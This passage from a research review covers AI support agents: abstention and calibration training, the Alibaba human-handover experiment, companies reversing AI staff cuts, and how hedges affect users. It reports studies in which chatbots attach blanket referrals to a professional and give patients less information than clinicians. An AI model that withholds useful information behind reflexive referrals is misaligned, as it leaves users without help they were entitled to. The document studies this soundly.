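The researchers also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, using data that showed only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the steps' confidences gave a better calibrated figure for the whole solution than taking the lowest one, but it left the individual steps overconfident. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, which is already suitably low for a wrong solution, so training does little to lower the confidence of any single step. When the lowest confidence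 is used for the whole solution, the model has to learn which step is weakest. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 before training to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication. A support agent trained this way might tell the employee that it is sure where the account page is but unsure whether her company lets staff see their keys.

### Why training on stated targets failed, and then worked

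Wu et al. attributed their failure with stated targets to noise from training on many targets at once. Other researchers suggested that one model lacks the capacity to follow them all. He et al. traced the problem to a single division.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. At a target of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers end up with −1 and abstentions with +1. At a target of 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The results are again −1 and +1, so this group trains the model the same way at both targets.

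The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and the model learns nothing from a group with only one kind. Groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

RLEC leaves out the division. In the example, a wrong answer then counts −0.5 at the lower target and −4.5 at the higher one. But penalties now grow without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with very high targets can dominate the training. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At the end, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all the rewards at a given target by the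 same positive number.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and general knowledge questions, with targets between 0 and 90%. They then tested the models on eight question sets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the model's abstention rates at different targets became almost identical again.

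The model therefore moved toward the 90% target without reaching it. It did better on competition maths, where He and colleagues raised the target one percentage point at a time and drew 1,024 answers at each target. Accuracy generally met the target, even between 90% and 95%, which was higher than any target used in training. As the target rose, wrong answers also declined much faster than right ones.

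On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the larger model's accuracy, by contrast, fell short of the target by 37 points on average, and it scored lower overall than it would have by always abstaining. It declined more of these questions than a model trained only to be right, but the training hadn't taught it to judge well which ones to decline.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using software to withhold any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the target. Always abstaining would score 0.

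| Model and method | Accuracy if it must answer | Average shortfall from the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4 billion parameters, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

RLCR and RLEC suit different jobs, and neither is clearly better overall. Only RLCR gives the agent a confidence number that it can pass on to the user. But in the competition maths test, every confidence the RLCR model stated was a multiple of 10%, so with the reset's threshold of 92.5%, software could act only on answers given with 100% confidence.

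Moon's attempt to train a model to follow a target shows how easily such training can fail. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on examples of when to answer at targets of 50% and 90%. At a target of 30%, which it had not been trained on, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter target of 50%. A version trained on four targets correctly answered fewer questions as the target rose, with 64% answered at a target of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, that version answered 93% of questions at the 75% target.

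Moon trained by imitating examples, while He and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so RLEC may hold up better. But companies often tell support agents to be brief, so anyone relying on a trained target should test it with the full instructions the agent will have in deployment.

### Putting a price on the fallback

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies dynamic abstention, in which a model can abandon an answer partway through. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r, which represents the value of what happens next, such as handing the question to a human expert or a more capable model. After each token, a probe estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, and the model stops if the estimate falls below r.

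They proved that, with accurate estimates, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the answer or always going straight to the fallback. But it can do worse than waiting until a fixed point to decide, if an answer that looked hopeless would have recovered by then.

In their tests, the rule was most useful on hard problems. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, solved 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems. When the researchers set r so that it abandoned 90% of them, it solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for methods that decided at a fixed point. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

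Losing the technician lowers r, because r is the value of the fallback. If a right answer, which wastes no time, scores 1 and a wrong one, which wastes 60 minutes, scores 0, then a handover that wastes 15 minutes is worth 0.75, and waiting until morning, which wastes 45, is worth 0.25. At closing time, the company lowers r from 0.75 to 0.25, and the agent finishes some answers that it would have abandoned during the day. The probe estimates only whether the answer will be right, so it doesn't need retraining when r changes.

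A helpdesk would need more than one value of r, however. The scheme uses the same reward r for every question, but waiting is worth 0.925 for the reset, where a wrong answer wastes 600 minutes. The software would have to detect which kind of fix the agent was writing before it could choose r. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, and the published tests were on maths and on avoiding toxic text.

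### Telling the model that nobody is there

None of the following experiments varied whether help was available while keeping everything else the same. Davidov and colleagues used r to adjust how often the model abstains, but did not test what it did when a fallback was removed. In the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a person could always take the case, and only the price of asking changed. In the tests by Kalai, Moon, and Zong and their colleagues, abstaining earned points but did not pass the question to anyone else.

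Some of the routing systems described earlier do use expert availability as an input. Saketos and colleagues' system counts the cases in the experts' queue, and Dang and colleagues' system receives a list of the experts present. In both, separate software decides where a case goes, so they don't show how a language model would respond to "Nobody is on duty until eight" in its instructions. It might answer more freely because abstaining now leaves the user stuck, or become more cautious because nobody can fix a mistake. For the reset, more caution would be closer to right.

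Before relying on an agent to adjust when told that no technician is on duty, a company could test it. It would ask the agent the same questions three times, adding a sentence that says a technician is on duty, one that says nobody is, or an irrelevant one of similar length. The irrelevant sentence is needed because Moon's results show that extra wording alone can change how often a model answers. Half the questions should call for harmless fixes and half for fixes that could erase files. If the agent correctly accounts for the harm a mistake could do, it would offer many more harmless fixes when nobody is on duty, but hardly any more dangerous ones. If both rise by the same amount, the agent is reacting to the sentence without accounting for that harm. The company should then use the sentence only to guide what the agent tells the user, and have software set the threshold for abstaining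 based on the staff schedule and the kind of fix.

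## What have customer service and IT helpdesks shown about removing people?

Nobody seems to have published a test like that on a live service. The nearest evidence comes from companies that put an AI agent in front of real customers. Most kept human staff to back it up, and a few removed the staff and then partly reversed that decision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the best data, from a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

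### The Alibaba experiment

In 2024 about 38,000 remote workers answered Taobao customers' questions by chat. Alibaba picked 647 of them at random for the experiment. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of these workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 kept answering all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started, so the researchers could compare each worker with their own earlier record.

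The agent took only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. It diagnosed the problem from the customer's orders and earlier messages, asked follow-up questions, and proposed a solution from Alibaba's written procedures. The supervising worker, who typically had about three chats open at once, could take over at any time. Two algorithms could also hand the chat to the worker, one by checking for frustration in the customer's wording and the other by checking for requests that had drifted beyond what the agent could handle. Neither estimated whether the agent's answer was right, so a customer who calmly accepted a wrong answer would probably not have triggered a handover.

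In one chat the paper reproduces, a customer asked why a refund came to 598 when they had paid 653. The agent followed its procedure and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. A worker then took over, found that the customer had left a service fee out of the refund request, and refunded the rest.

Chats about standard problems were about 15% shorter when the agent handled them, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In an hourly rather than daily analysis, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Repeat contacts were already common on Taobao, where 43% of all chats led to one.

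The researchers then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with chats that workers in the other group had handled alone. The paired chats had similar customers, workers, problems and opening messages. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches, depending on whether a worker stepped in and why.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
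| Algorithm detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before either algorithm | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper prints the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. Those are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.)

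A person had to take over 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had selected them as routine. On average, each kind of handover took longer than having a person handle the chat from the start, so all of the time saved came from the other 35%. Because so few chats were eligible, the agent would have completed only about 2% of a supervising worker's chats without help. Language models have improved a lot since August 2024, so an agent built on a current one would probably complete more.

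When the agent couldn't handle a request, the worker usually resolved it. Customers waited longer, but they rated the service as highly as customers who dealt with a person throughout, and they were about as likely to come back.

The chats that nobody took over are harder to interpret. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower. The researchers think the way the agent communicated put customers off, even though the agent solved their problems about as often. That may be right, but only about one customer in six left a rating, and customers who didn't return may have given up.

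### Why late handovers failed

The frustration algorithm tended to call a worker late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Judging by the paper's averages, the agent and the customer had exchanged messages roughly seven times by then, compared with about three when the other algorithm called for help.

The researchers suggest that workers made less effort with frustrated customers because they saw little chance of saving these chats. The researchers had a language model score what workers wrote after taking over, and checked a sample of its scores against human judgements. Workers were proactive in 44% of the chats with frustrated customers, compared with 57% of those where the request had been too hard for the agent. With frustrated customers, they also sent fewer messages (8.9 on average instead of 10.0) and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

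These differences in effort are real but small. A drop of one message in ten seems unlikely to explain a fall of almost one point in ratings, so the customers' frustration probably mattered more than the workers' response to it.

When workers stepped in earlier, before either algorithm, ratings fell by about half a point instead of almost a full point, and repeat contacts may have declined. But Alibaba didn't randomise the timing, and workers may have chosen chats they thought they could rescue. A company could test how much timing matters by randomly making the frustration algorithm more sensitive for some customers than for others.

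If timing matters, a callback is a poor substitute for a handover. Taobao's late handovers came minutes into a chat, but an employee whose AI support agent can't solve her problem at eleven at night waits nine hours for a technician. She may find the wait easier to accept if the agent admits early that it can't help, rather than after seven rounds of failed suggestions.

### What supervised chats leave out

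A worker supervised every one of the agent's chats, so the 35% that ran without help were those in which neither the worker nor either of two algorithms had intervened. They were also simpler, with 73% about payments, compared with 41% of the chats where the request was too hard for the agent. The experiment shows that an agent can finish such chats without increasing repeat contacts, but not what would have happened in the other 7,195 chats if nobody had been there to take over.

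Another weakness of the comparison between kinds of handover is that the researchers could match chats on how they began, but not on how a customer would respond to the agent. Some of the customers who became frustrated with the agent would have become frustrated with a person too, so the figures for that group probably exaggerate the harm the agent did. The same problem makes the unescalated chats look better than they should, because customers whose chats went badly moved into one of the other groups.

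People handled most Taobao chats, so customers who came back also had a good chance of reaching a person. Customers who know they will only get the same agent again have less reason to return, so without staff the rate of repeat contacts could fall while the service gets worse.

The experiment did find a benefit from keeping people. Workers who supervised the agent did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves, which were about 2% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. They switched away from those chats less often, presumably because the agent had taken some of the other work. These small gains applied to 94% of all chats, and ratings across the whole service did not clearly decline. A company that used the time saved to cut staff would probably lose these gains.

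Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but the paper describes only payment by volume for the chats open to the agent. Workers who wanted the bonus had a reason to focus on their own chats. Pay can't explain why frustrated customers got less effort than customers with hard requests, though, since it was the same for both.

A company that makes deep staff cuts may be left with a small team that sees only the cases the agent has failed to solve. The researchers expect these specialists to notice trouble sooner, but also to lose touch with ordinary problems and tire from dealing with frustrated customers. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, because the same workers supervised the agent and handled their own chats.

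### Agents that still have people behind them

The British bank NatWest designed an AI agent to pass every case on to a specialist team. The agent questions customers who report a suspicious payment and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team can take it. A second agent watches for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and directs them to a better route, such as a specialist team's phone line. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second agent had a precision and a recall above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of its handovers were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the warranted handovers.

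Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 customers need a handover. With precision and recall of exactly 90%, the agent would hand over 900 of them, along with 100 customers who didn't need it, and miss the other 100 who did. At NatWest, those missed customers would stay in a chat that is meant to end with a specialist team anyway. Without staff, the agent could still identify the 900 but would have nowhere to send them.

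NatWest measured precision and recall with a set of trigger phrases, so the figures may not hold for a vulnerable customer who uses none of them. The bank's other results don't come from live customers either. In about 3,000 cases, language models simulated customers from transcripts of real calls, and the triage agent classified the cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. The gain was 16.0% when the bank's own specialists tested the agent. NatWest published only these gains, so outsiders can't work out how many customers the agent would send to the wrong team.

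Atreya and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade conversations and compared its yes-or-no grades with the specialists'. The grades matched 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy and following the rules, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. A company that replaced its supervisors with an AI monitor might therefore miss many of the frustrated customers, who had the worst results at Alibaba.

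*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service agent that can answer, ask a question or hand over to a person. The language model can propose a handover, but ordinary software uses the state of the conversation to decide whether to make it. The software also limits how many times the agent may ask for clarification. Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of the agent's live conversations to be accurate, compared with 79.0% for the older system, which only searched the company's help articles and wrote an answer.

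Most of the agent's mistakes in testing came from the articles it received. On 309 test questions, the right article was almost always among the top 50 search results but came first only 56% of the time, and replacing one language model with another changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Retraining the software that ranks articles raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5% in 200 test conversations, a difference of only four conversations, which could be chance.

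If the company removed its support staff, it would also lose a source of corrections, because staff receive the unresolved conversations and mark which article would have answered the question. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how well the agent chose when to hand over, so their accuracy figure applies to a service with a human fallback and doesn't measure how much the fallback contributed.

### Commonwealth Bank

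In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

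The Finance Sector Union denied that the workload had fallen. It wrote in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the job cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*) that the bank had not considered everything relevant to its business and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose whether to keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly accounted for the rise in calls continuing for several months.

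Both sides could have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while staff still get more calls than before, if the weekly total rises by more than 2,000. The bank's figure looks like a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. Split among 45 full-time workers, it comes to about nine calls a day each, which would fill a shift only if calls averaged around fifty minutes. The bank may have had other savings in mind, but it hasn't published its calculation.

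The bank admitted only that its staffing forecast was wrong. It released nothing about how often the bot gave wrong answers or how many callers it left stuck. The plan would have kept the human fallback, since the 45 jobs were fewer than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff. Callers would have waited longer but could still have reached a person.

The bank continued to pursue AI in customer service after the reversal. In 2026 it was preparing to extend an agent that connects customers with appropriate support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

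### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, went much further and stopped hiring for more than a year while it expanded its use of AI. In a press release, Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of its customer service chats. The company claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched people on customer satisfaction and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with eleven before.

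In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". In the interview, which appears in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person if they wanted one.

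Klarna first restored human staff through a pilot scheme with two remote workers, who could log in when they chose. It hoped the scheme would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it employed through other companies. Klarna had kept those outsourced agents throughout, so customers weren't left without people even when it was most enthusiastic about AI. Siemiatkowski's complaint was partly about these agents. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports his view that outsourced agents had known little about the product and followed rigid templates.

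The share of work done by Klarna's assistant kept growing. Klarna said it was doing the work of 800 agents in May 2025 and 853 by the third quarter. Customer Experience Dive reported that quarter that the company put its savings at $60 million. Klarna's reversal was mainly a commitment to keep a person available for customers who ask for one.

Klarna has not published figures that show what "lower quality" meant. Its 2024 claims are compatible with a drop in quality, because an average satisfaction score can stay level if the assistant does better on the many simple questions and worse on the few hard ones. Siemiatkowski described this pattern, saying that the assistant was often more efficient than people at basic tasks such as checking a payment, while customers with complex problems were happier with a skilled person. The 25% fall in repeat enquiries was also easier to achieve because,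 as he admitted, Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been very good beforehand.

### Reversals in 2026

By late 2026 employers used the term "AI boomerang" for hiring people back after replacing them with AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control fell short. That is the largest named reversal in the article, but it involved car quality, not customer support. The article's only named customer service case is Klarna.

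Estimates of how common reversals are tend to be about a third. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they cut because of AI. Neither figure is specific to support desks, and regret can be about cost or morale as well as customers.

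Publicity could make these reversals look rarer or more common than they are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes recruitment tests, told Bussewitz that companies often keep such reversals quiet. But a company whose cuts went smoothly has no reversal to report. Some sources describing the trend, including SHL and the recruitment firm Robert Half, also earn money from hiring.

Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that companies often overlook work outside employees' formal job descriptions. Other experts told Bussewitz that firms don't always document their procedures well. A support agent can only look up what somebody has written down, so a company that dismisses staff before recording what they know may lose information its help system needs.

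### IT helpdesks

No experiment like Alibaba's seems to exist for IT helpdesks. There also seem to be no independent figures for how many problems an AI agent resolves, how many tickets employees reopen or how many cases need a technician, so conclusions about helpdesks have to rest partly on extrapolating from customer service.

The closest published example comes from human resources, another kind of internal helpdesk. IBM's agent answers 94% of employees' queries, according to Illingworth, which leaves 6% for somebody else. IBM sells AI software, so this is best treated as a vendor's figure. It also measures how many queries the agent answers, not how many it answers correctly. Information Age reports that IBM rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI.

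Even a company with good records could misread them after its technicians leave. Suppose 100 employees contact the helpdesk. The agent closes 75 tickets and escalates the other 25, which technicians resolve. Five of the agent's fixes don't work, and those employees reopen their tickets. The escalation rate is 25%, and the reopening rate for the agent's tickets is about 7%.

If the company now removes the technicians and has the agent close all 100 tickets, sending the 25 hard cases a link to a help page, the escalation rate drops to zero. Thirty employees still have a problem, but if only ten of them reopen their tickets, the reopening rate is just 10%. Neither rate shows how many employees still need help. To find out, the company would have to contact a sample of people whose tickets it had closed.

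Alibaba's results suggest that IT helpdesks could lose a lot by removing people. People were best at rescuing chats in which the AI agent had reached the limit of its abilities, and such cases probably make up much of a technician's work. An IT agent's job is easier in other ways, because it can often test its own work, for example by checking whether an employee can now sign in, whereas a customer service agent may never get feedback on whether its explanation of a refund was right.

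But an IT agent can also do more damage, because it may have permission to change accounts and devices. An employee who is only given advice can stop if something looks wrong, but if the agent acts for her, she may find out only afterwards. In that case, how much a technician's absence matters depends on who can reverse the action.

| Agent's mistake | Who can reverse it | What changes without a technician |
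|---|---|---|
| Changes a printer setting | The employee | Very little |
| Disables the wrong account | An administrator | The damage lasts until an administrator returns |
| Erases a laptop that has no backup | Nobody | Nobody is there to stop it beforehand |

The second kind of mistake is the easiest to overlook because it looks minor during the day. If an employee would lose 30 minutes to a wrong change to her account when a technician can reverse it, and 15 minutes to a handover, the agent should act if it is more than 50% confident. At night, the same mistake might lock her out of work due by morning and lose her 240 minutes, while she would lose 45 if her original problem waited until then. The threshold rises to 1 − 45/240, or about 81%. By contrast, for an ordinary fix that she can try and abandon, the technician's absence lowered the threshold from 75% to 25%.

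A lockout can also cut an employee off from other sources of help. Many companies use one account for email, chat, internal help pages and the ticket system. If the agent disables that account by mistake, the employee can't reopen her ticket or write to a colleague, and she may not be able to reach the agent. The employee with the locked laptop still had her phone and a working account. If the agent had made a mistake while resetting her sign-in details, she could have lost access to the page where her recovery key was stored.

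A company can limit this risk without knowing how well calibrated its agent is. When the last administrator goes off duty, it can withdraw the agent's permission to make changes that only an administrator can reverse, and have the agent prepare them for approval in the morning. It can also keep one way to get help without signing in, such as a phone line or a public web form, and make sure the agent can't disable it.

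## What should the assistant tell the user about its uncertainty?

Chatbots often deal with doubt by telling the user to consult a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do this with mental health questions. The researchers wrote 19 cases, such as a person with moderate depression, and worded each one as if it came from a clinician, a family member or the patient. They then put five questions about each version to 41 models, three times each, and collected 35,055 responses. Overall, 85% of the responses advised consulting a professional, with a rate of 95% for patients and family members and 66% for clinicians.

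A language model counted the responses that contained the advice, and it may have overcounted. It found the advice in 85% of the 200 responses that people also checked, while the people found it in 74%. The difference between clinicians and everyone else is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all 41 models.

The clinical facts were the same in each version, so the advice depended heavily on who was asking. The advice could also replace information. When asked what it would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the model suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the US, in 92% of responses to clinicians but only 18% of responses to patients. A patient who can see a doctor will probably hear about the drug there, but one who can't may never hear of it.

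For the locked-out employee, this advice would be "contact your IT department". Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 answers right and adds that sentence to 95 of them. Even if all five answers without it were right, 65 of the other 95 (68%) would be too. Seeing the sentence should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that an answer is right by less than two percentage points. The advice would still be useful during the day, when she could follow it.

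Legal chatbots behave similarly. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned 65 court cases into short conversations and ran them with 23 models. Of the 26,910 responses, 81.0% referred the user to a lawyer or another source of legal help, but only 61.5% did so firmly. The rate ranged from 38.8% to 96.0% between models. Since 58.4% of responses also gave the kind of specific advice that courts reserve for lawyers, at least 39% must have contained both advice and a referral.

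Of the 23 models, 22 referred people less often after the user's first message, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. The paper also concludes that newer models refer people less often, but the evidence for this is weak, since chance alone would produce such a trend about 8% of the time.

A referral differs from a disclaimer, which tells the user that the model isn't qualified to advise. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted only disclaimers. The one 2022 model tested included them in 26.3% of its answers to 500 medical questions, while the 2025 models included them in 0.97%. Chatbots can drop disclaimers and keep referrals, so this decline doesn't conflict with the results of Flathers and colleagues, who found a referral rate of 85% but disclaimers in only 11% of responses.

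Users probably lost little information about any particular answer when disclaimers declined, because "I am an AI, not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer is good or bad. The 2022 model put disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so they weren't concentrated where mistakes are dangerous, either.

### How people read an expression of doubt

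A model's internal probabilities can be a useful guide to its accuracy even when its explanations don't convey that information to users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

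Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. The shortest explanations had about 9 words and the longest, for one model, about 115. People's AUROC, a measure of how well they distinguished correct from incorrect answers (0.5 is chance), was 0.57 with the shortest and 0.54 with the longest. A support agent that adds background to a doubtful answer may therefore only make it more convincing.

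The researchers also had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

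The employee may know no more about disk encryption than those people knew about their quiz questions, but unlike them, she doesn't have to answer. She can leave the laptop alone if she knows this is the safe choice.

Small differences in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
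|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A writer might use "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably, but they are 32 points apart. The published figures all come in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

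Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how phrases that express uncertainty affect decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Half of the AI's answers to one group began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of its answers to another group began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

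| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

Only the first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, such as "it's not clear". People who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again than people who saw the impersonal ones. A company that judged wording by its users' trust might therefore choose the impersonal hedges, even though there is less evidence that they improve accuracy.

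Hedges also led people to check answers more often. In the first-person group, people used their own web searches for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Searching helps less with a company's own rules, which the employee can't look up on the public web.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those differences held elsewhere, random hedging would help only when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an agent that is usually right should hedge only the answers it doubts.

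Percentages have done less well so far. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

- A single percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more.
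- Percentages for each step of the reasoning had the same effect, and people also did less checking through web searches and links.
- Highlighting of doubtful words made people agree with the AI more.

No display reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers used the model's own percentages, and such figures are often too high. Each display also relied on a different method of estimating uncertainty, which could explain some of the differences in results. Still, the result for reasoning steps is a reason for caution about having an agent give its confidence in every instruction, because the employee might take a column of percentages to mean that somebody had already checked the instructions.

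None of these experiments compared a percentage with a phrase that expressed the same degree of doubt. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found words more intuitive and often misread numbers. But only a number lets two employees with different amounts to lose make different choices. The agent can use both, as in "I'm not sure, but there's about a 60% chance".

These experiments also don't show how people interpret expressions of doubt when they have nobody to ask. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of people using AI systems. Most tested how participants handled wrong answers, and none varied whether participants could reach a person. People on their own might check more carefully, or they might act on a doubtful answer because it is the only one they have. An experiment could test this by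 showing everyone the same reply and giving half of them a button that connects them to an expert.

### Giving the reason for abstaining

Escher and colleagues had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations. The attorneys complained, among other things, that some chatbots gave advice without asking for essential facts. Referring the user to a lawyer doesn't fix that, especially if the user can't afford one.

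*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a system asked about redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule, that employees qualify after two years of service, and tells the user they qualify. But the user has been employed for only fourteen months. The system would have avoided the mistake by asking how long the user had worked for their employer.

Baidya's system answers if it has everything it needs, asks the user for missing information if they could supply it, and abstains if nothing the user could tell it would help. When it abstains, it tells the user whether its documents don't cover the topic at all or cover it without the necessary detail.

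Baidya first tried using better search and fixed rules to make a model abstain when it should. Better search alone raised the rate of made-up answers from 42.7% to 51.7%, apparently because the model found more passages that looked relevant. The best version with fixed rules abstained on only 13.3% of the questions where it should have. A small Mistral model fine-tuned on worked examples abstained on 58.1%.

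The fine-tuned model was much worse at recognising when to ask than when to answer, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 32.6% and 71.2%. It chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of those in longer conversations. Baidya mostly blames the model's short input limit, which cut off earlier messages. A support agent with the same fault might ask the employee twice who owned the laptop before her, or give up after she had already explained.

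Conflicting documents need more care. One version of the system treated conflict as a reason to ask the user, and measured it by comparing numerical representations of the retrieved passages' meaning. Two policies that differ only by the word "not" could score as almost identical, and two compatible passages on different subjects could score as very different. The user may also be unable to settle the conflict. An employee who has never read the company's policy on recovery keys can't tell the agent which version is in force, but she can use the dates of the two versions.

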